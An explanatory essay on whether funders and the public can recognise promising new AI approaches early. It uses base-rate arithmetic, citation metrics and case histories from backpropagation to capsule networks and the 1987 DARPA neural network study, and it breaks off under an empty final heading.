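# How funders and the public can recognise a promising new approach to machine intelligence early

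## What counts as recognising a new approach to machine intelligence early?

Machine intelligence, or artificial intelligence (AI), is the ability of machines to do things that people need intelligence for, such as understanding speech or diagnosing an illness. Since the 1950s, researchers have tried several different ways to build such machines. Some looked hopeless for years before coming to dominate the field, while others attracted money and praise but later faded. Early recognition means correctly judging a new approach promising before most people accept that it works. It is hard to say whether anyone can do this reliably without first settling what counts as a new approach, how early the judgement must come, and how to tell later whether it was right.

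### Approaches and improvements

A new approach is a different basic way of building intelligent machines. A larger model or a cleaner set of data is an improvement within an existing approach. In *Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research*, Jensen, Danks and colleagues (2025) considered what might come after today's AI and set criteria for what would qualify. Two of their criteria apply here. An approach must be defined clearly enough that some research projects fit it and others don't. It must also include a method as well as a goal. "Machines with common sense" names only a goal, while "machines that pick up common sense by moving about in the physical world" is an approach because it also includes a method.

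Hand-written rules are one approach. MYCIN, a program built at Stanford between 1972 and 1980, used such rules to help physicians diagnose blood infections, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of US government support for computing. Neural networks are another approach. They learn from examples what people would otherwise have to write out as rules. The transformer, a neural network design from 2017, uses a mechanism called attention to give more weight to the parts of its input that matter most.

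A neural network consists of layers of simple calculating units, with each layer passing numbers to the next. Each connection between units has a strength, called its weight. To train the network, developers run many examples through it, and when it makes mistakes, an algorithm adjusts the weights so that later answers are slightly better. Developers don't specify which features the network should detect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how the first layers of an image network may come to detect edges and simple shapes, which deeper layers combine into faces or objects.

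It makes more sense to count the transformer as a new approach than as an improvement within an existing one, though the line between the two is unclear. Strictly, it is an improvement, because it is a neural network and learns in the same way as its predecessors. But most leading AI systems now use it, and a funder who had turned it down would have missed a major advance.

### Three moments

Recognition can happen before an idea exists, when somebody first publishes it, or after its first strong result. In AI, a strong result usually means a high score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to compare systems. For neural networks, the usual example is the 2012 ImageNet result in image recognition.

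Before an idea exists, there is nothing to judge, so a public funder can only decide how widely to spread its money. Jensen and colleagues say that US agencies supported neural network research for decades as part of a deliberately mixed portfolio, because its success was not easy to foresee. They are arguing for more such funding, so they have an interest in this account. An investor decides whether to keep some money free for ideas that do not exist yet. A member of the public decides, as a taxpayer and voter, whether to put up with spending with no foreseeable product.

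When an approach is first published, a funder has to decide whether to pay for the next experiment, which is often cheap. An investor has a harder problem, because being right about the idea doesn't help if the money runs out before it pays off. In the early 1970s James and Janet Baker, graduate students at Carnegie Mellon University, began recognising speech from the statistics of which words follow which, while most rivals relied on rules of English and on context. According to the National Research Council, their method soon outperformed the competition. Their company's general-purpose program for continuous speech went on sale in 1997. An investor who recognised the method's promise in 1975 would have been right but would have waited 22 years for that product. A newspaper reader who learns of an approach when it is first published only has to decide how much to believe, and can usually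 wait.

After a strong result, funders must decide whether to move money and people away from older approaches. Investors must decide whether the price already reflects the news, and the public must decide whether to act on it, for example when choosing what to study or what rules to ask of a government. Even then, people can fail to recognise a promising approach. DARPA, the US defence research agency, spent $3 million a year for five years from 1971 on speech understanding. One of the resulting systems, HARPY, came close to meeting the programme's goals and may have exceeded them. But nobody had fully settled the tests in advance, the researchers and managers argued over the scoring, and DARPA cancelled the follow-up.

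### Hits, misses and false alarms

A yes-or-no judgement of a candidate idea has four possible outcomes. Saying yes to a real breakthrough is a hit, and saying no to one is a miss. Saying yes to an idea that comes to nothing is a false alarm, and saying no to such an idea is a correct rejection.

Recall is the share of real breakthroughs that the judge flags. Precision is the share of flagged ideas that turn out to be breakthroughs. The base rate is the share of all candidate ideas, flagged or not, that turn out to be breakthroughs.

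Suppose 10 out of 1,000 ideas are real breakthroughs, and a judge flags 60% of the breakthroughs and 10% of the rest.

| | Real breakthrough | Not a breakthrough | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 6 | 99 | 105 |
| Passed over | 4 | 891 | 895 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Recall is 60%. Precision is 6 out of 105, or 5.7%. This is a good judge, six times as likely to flag a breakthrough as a dud, and yet more than 94% of the flagged ideas are duds. The reason is simply that there are so many duds to be wrong about. In general, with base rate *b*, recall *r* and false alarm rate *f* (the share of duds that the judge flags),

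$$\text{precision}=\frac{b\,r}{b\,r+(1-b)\,f}$$

Raising recall to 100% lifts precision to only about 9%. Cutting the false alarm rate from 10% to 1%, with recall still at 60%, lifts it to about 38%, but a judge who rejects more duds will normally reject more breakthroughs too. Precision also depends heavily on the base rate. With 50 real breakthroughs in the 1,000 instead of 10, the original judge's precision would be 24%. The 10 in 1,000 is only an illustration, since nobody knows the true figure for AI, and it depends on what one counts as an idea.

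The share of correct verdicts is a useless score here, because a judge who said no to everything would be right 990 times out of 1,000, while the judge in the example is right 897 times.

The judge is still useful despite low precision. The judge's 105 picks include six breakthroughs, while 105 ideas chosen at random would include about one. A public agency that can pay for all 105 does very well, but an investor who can afford only ten of them will more often than not miss all six breakthroughs.

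People find this arithmetic hard. Doctors face the same problem with screening tests. *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency?* uses the example of a mammogram that detects 90% of cancers and gives a false alarm in 9% of healthy women. If 1% of the women screened have cancer, about 9% of those who test positive have it. Studies repeatedly find that most physicians cannot do this calculation. Using counts instead of percentages helps somewhat. In the trial *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks*, 36% of medical and psychology students solved such a problem when it used counts, compared with 22% when it used odds and likelihood ratios.

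Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, applied the same reasoning to science. He argued that a published finding is less trustworthy when fewer of the ideas under test in its field were true to begin with, when more money is at stake, and when more teams are chasing the same kind of result. The last two conditions describe AI rather well at the moment, so a flag may mean least in a fashionable field.

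### Who decides afterwards what was real

The table works only if somebody can eventually say which ten ideas were the breakthroughs. In practice, people judge this by citations, adoption, or what the resulting systems can do.

Citations, the later papers that list a given paper among their references, are the easiest to count. The big AI papers do rank high. In *Science's golden oldies*, Van Noorden (2025) reported that the transformer paper was the third most cited work in papers from 2023. But a set of global cancer statistics came second, and a guide to a method of analysis in psychology came fifth. Kieron Burke, co-author of the materials physics paper in fourth place, doubts that many researchers read the original papers. The University of Toronto's *Four papers authored by U of T scholars* describes a similar ranking for the whole century, with the transformer paper seventh, the 2012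 ImageNet paper eighth and a review of deep learning sixteenth. A high count shows that a paper is useful to cite, not that it is a breakthrough. Citations can also go to the wrong paper. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a neural network pioneer who is not neutral on the matter, told Van Noorden that some of the most famous AI papers failed to cite the original work.

Citations agree only loosely with expert opinion. *Journal of the American Chemical Society* articles that chemists had picked as the most significant in an issue did not collect many more citations than the others. *A memory-theoretic account of citation propagation* reports a correlation of 0.19 after 13 years, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. This could mean that the chemists judged poorly or that citations measure significance poorly. AI conferences give "test-of-time" awards to older papers with lasting influence. *Causality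 for Natural Language Processing* (2025) compared 72 winners with 720 random papers from the same conferences and years, and found a correlation of 0.49 between citations and winning. That figure may overstate how well citations match expert opinion, since award committees can look up citation counts before they vote.

Timing is another problem. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, went through 22 million papers looking for ones that lay ignored for years and then took off. Their "beauty coefficient" takes the straight line from a paper's citations in its first year to those in its peak year, and adds up how far the real count fell short of the line along the way:

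$$B=\sum_{t=0}^{t_m}\frac{\ell_t-c_t}{\max(1,c_t)}$$

Here $c_t$ is the number of citations in year *t* after publication, $\ell_t$ is the height of the line in that year, and $t_m$ is the peak year. A paper whose citations climb steadily scores zero. A 1951 physics paper that few people cited until 1994 scores 1,722. A statistics paper that Karl Pearson published in 1901 received few citations for more than a century. Most papers have low scores, but the scores range continuously from ordinary to extreme, so late recognition is not limited to a few exceptional papers. Anyone who grades a judge's picks by five-year citation counts will therefore count some hits as false alarms.

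Some researchers try to repair citations with cleverer formulas. The "disruption index" looks at whether later papers cite a work alone or together with the older works it built on:

$$D=\frac{N_i-N_j}{N_i+N_j+N_k}$$

$N_i$ counts later papers that cite only the work itself, $N_j$ those that cite both the work and its references, and $N_k$ those that cite only the references. The idea is that a real break with earlier work makes that work unnecessary. Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, note that three citing papers are enough for a score of 0.33. They also relabelled a chart from a 2026 *Science* article by Cui and colleagues and found that its two most "disruptive" countries are Iraq and Nigeria, where 57.5% and 56% of papers score above zero, against 26.9% in China. They suspect that the index reflects the referencing habits of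 small, underfunded research systems, or local references replacing international ones. That seems much more plausible than Iraq and Nigeria producing the most disruptive science.

Citation data now also includes references to works that do not exist. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found such references in nearly 300 papers from language-AI conferences in 2024 and 2025. Half of those papers came from a single conference in 2025. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) reports at least 53 such papers among the 5,290 that the AI conference NeurIPS accepted in 2025, or about 1%. That share is small, and an invented reference adds nothing to any real paper's citation count, so rankings are probably little affected. But the invented references do suggest that some authors cite works they have never opened.

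*SciImpact* (2026) uses several measures, including awards, patents, media coverage and the use of released models and datasets. This is sensible, though some measures take much longer than others. A conference gives its best-paper award within months, while a Nobel committee may take decades.

Adoption, meaning that people start using an approach, can mislead even though it sounds more solid than citations. Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, argued that an idea can win because it suits the chips and software of its day, and that a better idea which doesn't suit them can look like a failure. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) adds that once a method is in fashion, more people tune it, its results improve, and the improvement looks like proof that it was better all along. The result also depends on when adoption is measured. In the late 1990s, expert systems, which were programs of hand-written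 rules in the tradition of MYCIN, still made up about 70% of the commercial AI market by one estimate that the National Research Council cites, so anyone judging by adoption then would have picked hand-written rules as the successful approach.

A system's abilities are closest to what funders and the public care about, and researchers mostly measure them with benchmarks. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and only 16% came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to show whether a difference between systems was more than chance. A typical flaw is reusing questions from an exam that bans calculators. The examiners chose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a high score is little evidence that a system can handle harder numbers. A worse problem is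 what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls data contamination, where scores rise because the test questions were in the system's training data.

### Hindsight and the forgotten duds

People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how likely it looked beforehand, which psychologists call hindsight bias. *Complexity in simulation-based education* cites a count of more than 800 articles on it. In an experiment reported in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, participants who had learned the outcome gave it a 59% probability. When then asked to answer as if they did not know it, they gave 49%. So people can partly correct for the bias when asked.

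Hindsight bias has more than one part, and the parts don't always occur together. In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, people's memories of what they had expected shifted towards what happened, but their ratings of how foreseeable and inevitable it was fell. For AI, the shift in memory is probably the bigger worry. An expert who says in 2026 "I always thought neural networks would work" may be sincere, and the only real check is what that person wrote or funded at the time.

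Survivorship bias comes from the sample, so it would remain even if everyone's memory were perfect. Histories of science contain many stories of experts dismissing an idea that later triumphed, but hardly anyone writes about the ideas that experts were right to dismiss. In the example of the 1,000 ideas, the judge passed over 895, and only four of those will have books written about them. An idea the judge passed over has about a 1 in 224 chance of success, less than half the 1 in 100 chance for the whole group. Yet someone who read only the four books could easily conclude that rejection by experts is a good sign.

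The same thing happens with successes, where the six hits make a backer look like a visionary and the 99 false alarms are forgotten. A fair test of anyone's ability to recognise new approaches early must start from a full list of candidates, including those that later failed, drawn up before the outcomes were known, with the judge's verdicts recorded at the time.

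## How early could past breakthroughs in AI have been seen?

Nobody kept such a list for AI. The next best option is to take approaches whose outcomes are now known and look at what was public at the time. Five successes and one failure follow. For each, three dates matter: when the method was first published, when it first clearly beat the leading alternative, and when most of the field adopted it. These cases allow a comparison between the early evidence for the successes and the early evidence for the failure, but six cases picked in hindsight can't be used to measure anyone's recall or precision.

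### Deep neural networks, 1986 to 2012

When a deep neural network, one with many layers, gives a wrong answer, it is hard to work out which of its many weights to change. Backpropagation does this by starting from the error at the output and working back through the layers, calculating how much a small change in each weight would have reduced the error. Several people had come up with the method earlier, but it had little effect. Interest rose sharply in 1986, when David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that networks trained this way could learn several layers of features for language and vision tasks, according to *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* (Hsu, 2025), a history from the Computer History Museum.

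Over the next 20 years there was real evidence for neural networks, but only on a narrow range of tasks. Yann LeCun, who had worked with Hinton in Toronto, got networks to read handwritten numbers very well using convolutional networks, which apply the same small feature detectors at every position in an image. On most other tasks, neural networks did not consistently beat other methods. *DARPA's Role in Machine Learning* (Alspector and Dietterich, 2020) describes how researchers moved in the 1990s to statistical methods with similar abilities and better mathematical foundations, which was a sensible choice given the results at the time.

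Everybody lacked data and computing power, and both came from outside neural network research. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, began ImageNet, a set of labelled images, in 2006, against the conventional wisdom of her field. When she finished it in 2009, it was several orders of magnitude larger than any earlier set. The chip maker Nvidia released software in 2007 that let programmers use its graphics chips for other kinds of calculation. In 2011 DanNet, a convolutional network from Jürgen Schmidhuber's laboratory in Switzerland, used such chips to win four image recognition contests. That was arguably the first clear win, but the datasets were small and most vision researchers did not change their methods.

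The annual ImageNet contest was harder, with 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories. The usual score was the top-5 error, the share of test images for which the right label was not among the system's five best guesses. The best entry in 2010 had an error of 28.2%, and after two more years of work the best published error on the same images was still 25.7%. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered the network now called AlexNet, which they describe in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. Their entry had an error of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. It averaged the answers of seven networks, but a single network reached 18.2%. Training one took five to six days on two graphics cards, in a computer that Krizhevsky kept in his bedroom at his parents' house.

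When Krizhevsky presented the result in Florence in October 2012, veteran vision researchers were unconvinced, but LeCun called it a turning point. According to Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, the leading computer vision conference had rejected a paper by LeCun and his collaborators because it used neural networks and so offered no insight into how to design a vision system. That is a poor reason to reject a method that works, although the three winners are not neutral witnesses.

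Companies recognised the importance of the result within about two months. In December 2012 Google, Microsoft, Baidu and the London start-up DeepMind bid for the three-person company that the winners had set up, and Google won with a bid of $44 million, according to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*. The purchase became public in March 2013, and Facebook hired LeCun that December, as the machine learning blog Marginally Interesting (2014) noted. Peter Norvig of Google later told MIT Technology Review that the company had offered Hinton the chance to run models 100 times bigger than anyone else's. So Google saw more in the result than a good image classifier and was betting that bigger networks would be better still. Most vision researchers switched to neural networks within a year or two.

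### Diffusion models, 2015 to 2020

A diffusion model makes pictures by learning to remove noise. During training, a program takes a real image and spoils it in many small steps, each time shrinking the pixel values slightly and adding a little randomness:

$$x_t=\sqrt{1-\beta_t}\;x_{t-1}+\sqrt{\beta_t}\;\varepsilon$$

Here $x_t$ is the image after step *t*, $\varepsilon$ is random noise, and $\beta_t$ sets how much noise the step adds. The 2020 version used 1,000 steps, with $\beta_t$ rising from 0.0001 to 0.02, which left less than 1% of each original pixel value. A neural network learns to undo the steps. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and uses the network to undo all the steps, from last to first.

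Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, took the idea for diffusion models from the physics of how ink spreads through water and published it in 2015. The leading image generators at the time were generative adversarial networks, or GANs, which train two networks against each other. GANs were hard to train and sometimes made only a few kinds of picture. Diffusion models made more varied pictures, but these looked worse and took far too long to make. "I don't think at the time this was seen as exciting," Sohl-Dickstein said in Quanta Magazine's *The Physics Principle That Inspired Modern AI Art* (2023).

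In 2019 Yang Song, a doctoral student at Stanford, and his adviser published a method closely related to diffusion models. Song had never heard of diffusion models, and learned of the connection when Sohl-Dickstein emailed him. Jonathan Ho, who had just finished a doctorate at Berkeley, combined the two lines of work in 2020. Ho told Quanta Magazine that he knew he needed great-looking pictures to get anyone's attention.

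*Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho and colleagues, 2020) reported the best score yet on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs, but only matched an older GAN on larger pictures. The paper's public NeurIPS reviews are favourable. One reviewer welcomed proof that an intriguing old idea could match its rivals on quality, but worried that hundreds of steps per picture might be too slow for practical use. Another pointed out that a newer GAN was still ahead on the larger pictures. The meta-review, which sums up for the conference, was less enthusiastic and called the algorithm the same as Song's with different settings and a different network design.

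Song had used 10 levels of noise, while Ho used 1,000. If the meta-review is right, tuning accounted for much of the difference between an approach with a small following and one that came to dominate image generation. In 2021 researchers at OpenAI reported that diffusion models beat GANs on ImageNet pictures too, and by 2022 the commercial generators DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion both used them. Ho said, "I'm not going to pretend I saw all this coming."

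### The transformer, 2017

Before 2017, most language systems used recurrent networks, which take in words one after another. Each step needs the result of the one before, so training makes poor use of chips that are good at doing many calculations at once. The transformer drops this step-by-step reading. For every word, a mechanism called attention mixes in information from the other words in proportion to their relevance, and during training the network can do this for all the words of a text at once. *Attention is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer and reported that it translated better than existing systems with significantly less training time, so its first clear success was public as soon as the design was.

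In the public NIPS reviews of *Attention is All you Need* (2017), one reviewer called the work "already the talk of the community" and said that many people were trying to replicate it. This reviewer had spent a lot of time rebuilding the system, and added that none of the underlying techniques was strikingly new. All three reviews were positive, but no reviewer mentioned a use outside language. The reviewers saw a much better way to translate and parse sentences, and had no particular reason to expect that it would become the basis of most later AI.

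OpenAI, then a small research laboratory, had been training language models on Reddit posts and Amazon reviews. It quickly switched to the transformer, and one of its scientists said he made more progress with it in two weeks than in the previous two years, according to Big Think. By the end of 2018, Google and OpenAI had both built general language models on the transformer.

### Large language models, 2018 to 2020

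A language model learns to predict the next word in a text. The training needs no human labels, because the text contains the answer. Predicting well across billions of sentences takes some grasp of grammar, facts and argument. From 2018, OpenAI kept this method and tried making everything bigger.

In June 2018 its first model, GPT, had 117 million weights. After a little extra training for each task, it beat the best existing results on nine of 12 language tests. GPT-2, in February 2019, had 1.5 billion weights and set records on seven of eight tests of word prediction without any training on those tests. In January 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published a formula for the trend. When model size and data grow in step with compute *C*, the prediction error *L* (strictly, a measure of how surprised the model is by the next word) falls as

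$$L(C)\approx\left(\frac{C_0}{C}\right)^{0.05}$$

where $C_0$ is a constant. Ten times the compute cuts the error by about 11%, and the next factor of ten cuts it by 11% again. This seems a meagre return, but it held over many factors of ten with no sign of stopping. GPT-3 followed in May 2020 with 175 billion weights. It could pick up a new task from a few examples in its instructions. When asked for the last word of a passage, it was right 86% of the time, while the best earlier system had managed 68%.

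Some of this was visible sooner. Researchers at Baidu had published similar curves for translation, speech and images in December 2017. Sutskever had believed since about 2011 that neural networks would improve with more data, which is why he wanted to try ImageNet. The AlexNet paper said that its results should improve simply with faster chips and bigger datasets. The evidence was public, but acting on it meant spending millions of dollars on the assumption that the trend would continue. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, after GPT-2 and before GPT-3.

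Many serious people were doubtful. In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning, and a leading language conference gave their paper an award. Their argument was about understanding, so a model could be extremely useful without refuting it. But a funder who took it as a forecast of the models' abilities would not have funded them. Most of the public first encountered such models when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

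### Reasoning models, 2022 to 2025

Reasoning models write out their reasoning at length before they answer. Developers train them by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem whose answer a program can check, such as a sum or a coding task, and training makes the kinds of reasoning that led to correct answers more likely.

In the version that the Chinese company DeepSeek used, the model writes a group of answers to the same question, and each answer *i* gets a reward $r_i$. The training signal is how far that reward lies from the group's average $\bar r$, in units of the group's standard deviation $\sigma_r$:

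$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

Suppose four of 16 answers are right and score 1, and the rest score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the average from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives +1.73 for each right answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. Training then adjusts the weights to make the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are wrong, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing.

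A simpler form of the idea was public by March 2022, when Eric Zelikman and colleagues at Stanford and Google published STaR, a method in which a model writes out its reasoning and is retrained on the attempts that reached the right answer. Their models were small, and the work drew little attention. In July 2023 Noam Brown, who had built programs that beat professionals at poker, joined OpenAI and announced that he would try to make such methods general. The clear success came in September 2024 with OpenAI's o1, which solved 74% of the problems on a hard American school mathematics contest, against 12% for GPT-4o, the company's leading model without this training. OpenAI also showed that accuracy rose steadily with more training and with more computing time per problem, but did not publish the method.

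In January 2025 DeepSeek released its model R1, with the weights and a description of the training. One version, R1-Zero, started from a plain language model and saw no human examples of how to reason. During training, its score on the 2024 AIME, a US high-school maths contest, rose from 15.6% to 71%. A week after the release, investors wiped nearly $600 billion off Nvidia's market value because they expected cheaper methods to mean fewer chips. They had noticed the approach quickly but misjudged its effect on demand for chips, which kept growing. By the end of February, Google, Anthropic and xAI all had reasoning models.

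In this case, unlike the others, people inside OpenAI had results that outsiders could not see. The press reported on a secret OpenAI project on mathematical reasoning in November 2023, ten months before o1. A public funder or an ordinary investor had only those reports, STaR and Brown's announcement to go on.

### Capsule networks, 2011 to 2023

Hinton thought convolutional networks had a serious flaw. They handle an object that moves sideways in the picture well, but to recognise it from a new angle they need many more feature detectors or training examples. He proposed the capsule instead, a small group of units that outputs a vector (a list of numbers). The vector's length gives the probability that a particular object or part is present, and its direction describes the position, size and angle of the object or part.

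Capsules for parts then vote on wholes. A nose capsule and a mouth capsule each predict where the face should be, and if their predictions agree there probably is a face. In symbols, the total input to a higher capsule *j* is

$$\mathbf{s}_j=\sum_i c_{ij}\,W_{ij}\,\mathbf{u}_i$$

where $\mathbf{u}_i$ is the output of a lower capsule, the learned matrix $W_{ij}$ turns it into a prediction about the whole, and $c_{ij}$ is the share of its output that goes to *j*. These shares start out equal. Over a few rounds they grow wherever a prediction matches what the higher capsule ends up with, a process called routing by agreement.

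Hinton first published the capsule idea in 2011. In 2017 he said that he believed in the idea but nobody else was convinced and his papers all got rejected, a situation he was used to. NIPS then accepted *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules* (Sabour, Frosst and Hinton, 2017), which reported that a capsule network had an error of 0.25% on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, against 0.39% for a conventional network with four times as many weights. On pairs of overlapping digits, the capsule network's error was 5.2% and the conventional network's was 8.1%. On digits slightly stretched or rotated in ways that were not in the training data, a capsule network got 79% right and a conventional network 66%.

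The weak result was on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs. Seven capsule networks combined had an error of 10.6%, which Sabour and colleagues said was about what conventional networks achieved years earlier, when researchers first tried them on it. They blamed the varied backgrounds in the photographs. They also compared capsules to the neural networks used for speech recognition in the early 2000s, which were a better approach in principle but still needed many small insights. The comparison implied that capsules would eventually outperform conventional networks, a reasonable forecast that has so far been wrong.

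The computing blog The Morning Paper wrote in November 2017 of "big excitement" around *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules* (2017), but the public NIPS reviews were more divided. One reviewer thought the idea could come into heavy use. Another wondered whether ordinary deep networks might already do the same job without special routing. A third, whose comment was the most useful in hindsight, objected that digits are too easy a test and said that showing the same robustness on CIFAR-10 would change their vote.

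Many follow-up papers proposed new kinds of routing and capsule, but none of them scaled. *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale* (Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues, 2023) reviews the evidence. By 2019 one team had found that neither adding layers nor routing improved accuracy. In 2020 another found that removing the routing made the networks more robust to distortion, even though routing was supposed to explain that robustness. The best capsule system identified 60% of ImageNet pictures correctly on its first guess, while the best conventional networks and transformers identified 90% or more.

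Mitterreiter and colleagues then trained and examined networks of 121 different designs. The shares $c_{ij}$ were supposed to change from picture to picture, as different parts combined into different wholes, but in the middle layers they hardly changed. Many capsules also became inactive during training. In one typical design with 16 capsules per layer, about six were still active in the fourth layer.

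Two Google researchers, Barham and Isard, argued in *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut* (2019) that chips and software had become so specialised for standard networks that unusual designs run badly on them. Capsules were their main example. According to The Morning Paper, researchers who leave the mainstream lose so much speed that they give up. This is another case of Hooker's hardware lottery, and it may well explain why few people trained large capsule networks, but it doesn't explain why small ones failed to do what their designers said they did. More likely, this particular design was flawed. It is harder to say whether the broader idea could still work, since in 2000 most people would have dismissed deep neural networks with similar confidence.

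### Where the time went

| Approach | First published | First clear win | Wide adoption | Publication to win | Win to adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep neural networks | 1986 | 2012 (2011 on small datasets) | 2013–2014 | 26 years | 1–2 years |
| Diffusion models | 2015 | 2020 | 2022 | 5 years | 2 years |
| Transformer | June 2017 | June 2017 | 2018–2019 | none | 1–2 years |
| Large language models | June 2018 | February 2019 | Late 2022 | 8 months | Nearly 4 years |
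| Reasoning models | March 2022 | September 2024 | Early 2025 | 2½ years | Under 1 year |
| Capsule networks | 2011 | 2017, on digits only | Never | 6 years | – |

Some of these dates are debatable. Backpropagation is older than 1986, and GPT could count as a clear win in 2018. But most changes to the dates would not alter the broad pattern. The long waits came before an approach had clearly won, and the field usually moved to it within two years after that.

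Deep neural networks had to wait mostly for faster hardware. Hinton's computer in 1986 did fewer than 100,000 calculations a second, while the two graphics cards that trained AlexNet could do about 3 trillion at their peak. Even if the cards ran at a third of that speed, the same training would have taken more than 100,000 years on the 1986 machine and more than 1,000 on a 1993 machine, which was about 100 times faster. Better judgement could not have produced the ImageNet result then. Suitable chips and software existed by 2007 and the images by 2009, so if we count only the time after all of these were available, poor judgement caused about three years of delay. On a broader count, it also caused some of the earlier delay, because someone could have collected a large dataset sooner if the field had thought it worth doing.

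The five-year delay in diffusion models looks more like neglect. The CIFAR-10 image dataset already existed in 2015. Some of the delay was unavoidable, because Ho benefited from newer network designs and faster chips. But very few people were working on the problem, and one of the two students who revived the approach had not heard of it. A modest grant to someone willing to spend a year on tuning might have saved a good deal of time.

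Reasoning models had to wait for better language models. The formula for the training signal shows that a model learns nothing from a hard problem it never gets right, and in 2022 most models rarely got hard mathematics right. For large language models, much of the delay after 2019 came from raising money, building bigger computers and turning a text predictor into a product that ordinary people could use.

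### What the winners had in common

Several popular signs of promise do not distinguish the breakthroughs from capsules. Hinton co-authored the papers on both AlexNet and capsules. Reviewers rejected papers on neural networks and capsules but welcomed the transformer. Researchers were excited about the transformer and capsules but indifferent to diffusion. Both neural networks and capsules were inspired by the brain.

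A better sign was beating strong rivals on a task they were already trying hard to win. AlexNet did this on ImageNet, the transformer did it in translation, and o1 did it in mathematics. Capsules won on digits, where existing methods already made almost no mistakes, but were years behind on photographs. The 2020 diffusion paper falls in between, because it won on tiny pictures but only drew level on larger ones. A sceptic could have compared it to capsules, though it came much closer to the best existing methods on larger pictures than capsules did on photographs.

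The other good sign was that scaling up improved results. Removing any middle layer from AlexNet raised the error rate of its first guess by about two percentage points, and its results kept improving with larger networks and longer training. GPT and o1 were released with graphs that also showed gains from scaling up. Adding layers to capsule networks did not improve their accuracy.

However, both signs appear late. Neural networks had neither in 1995, and diffusion models had neither in 2015. At the end of 2017, a funder with one grant to give, choosing only between the original diffusion paper and the new capsule paper, would have had good reason to pick capsules. Capsules had better results against a conventional baseline, a more famous backer and a more enthusiastic audience. Diffusion could show only what Sohl-Dickstein remembered as coloured blobs that might be a truck if you squinted.

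## How well have funding agencies judged new approaches?

In 1987 DARPA had to decide whether to fund neural networks, with little more evidence than a funder choosing between diffusion models and capsules had in 2017. Backpropagation had become well known only the year before. In the summer of 1987, almost 2,000 people went to a conference on neural networks in San Diego. Some researchers thought that neural networks could solve problems that hand-written rules had not, while others suspected that they were old ideas and promises repackaged. DARPA paid for a five-month study, which MIT Lincoln Laboratory published as the *DARPA Neural Network Study* (1989). It is a rare detailed record of a funder trying to judge an approach long before it succeeded.

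### Five months of panels

Jasper Lupo, who managed research on automatic target recognition at DARPA, first invited position papers on what neural networks might do and received almost 300. The study then ran from 8 October 1987 to 26 February 1988. Five panels examined the state of the technology, the theory, simulation tools, applications and new hardware, and a sixth drew up a plan for DARPA. Panel members met almost daily, heard about 250 presentations and interviewed hundreds of researchers.

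Many of the panellists advocated the approach they were judging. The study's director, Bernard Widrow of Stanford, had built some of the first neural networks around 1960 and became president of the International Neural Network Society later in 1988. Widrow, David Rumelhart and several other leading neural network researchers sat on the panel that wrote the plan. The applications panel had a member from Nestor, a company that sold neural network software, and the study's overview features two Nestor products. In such a young field, nearly everyone who understood the subject had a stake in it. Still, researchers who are asked how much money their own field should get will usually recommend a large sum, as these panellists did.

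The organisers also brought in outsiders and critics. Three former DARPA directors sat on the steering committee. Marvin Minsky of MIT, co-author of a famous attack on early neural networks, gave a talk titled "Progress in Neural Networks?" The physicist Richard Feynman asked three questions that the panels kept coming back to. What good are neural networks? How do you know that? And what other techniques could do the same job, and how well do they work?

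Anyone can ask these questions about a new approach without knowing the mathematics. The comparison with other techniques is the hardest question for an enthusiast, since an approach can work well and still be no better than existing ones. The study's evidence was also weakest on this question. One network learned from about 165 recordings to distinguish ten vowels, and its error rate was the same as that of the best conventional program. Another learned from 104 sonar echoes to distinguish a rock from a metal cylinder, and it correctly classified 90% of 104 new echoes. According to the overview, that "compares favorably" with human operators and conventional programs, but the overview gives no figures for either.

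The panels made a worse comparison with Nestor's system for reading handwritten Japanese. The system recognised about 2,500 characters with better than 92% accuracy, and the panels compared this with the 1,800 to 3,000 characters that an average Japanese reader knows. But the system misread about one character in every 12 or 13, more often than an average Japanese reader would.

The panels heard about 77 applications and looked closely at 11, of which four were in real use. One assessed loan applications, one monitored a production line for fluorescent bulbs, and one recognised 100 spoken words. The fourth, and the most commercially successful, was a device that stabilised voice signals on nearly all long-distance telephone lines. It contained a single artificial neuron, so it was a neural network only in a loose sense.

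Widrow thought neural networks attracted so much hype because researchers talk about modelling the brain and building computers with brain-like parts and abilities. He considered the work serious, but said that work of this type often seems sensational, and that the extravagant claims made other scientists suspicious and made it hard for DARPA to get involved. He thought the remedy was to show that neural networks could solve important, difficult problems in a "unique and superior way". If Widrow was right about the cause, hype is poor evidence for or against an approach, because the promise of brain-like machines will attract it whether or not the machines work.

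### What the study got right and wrong

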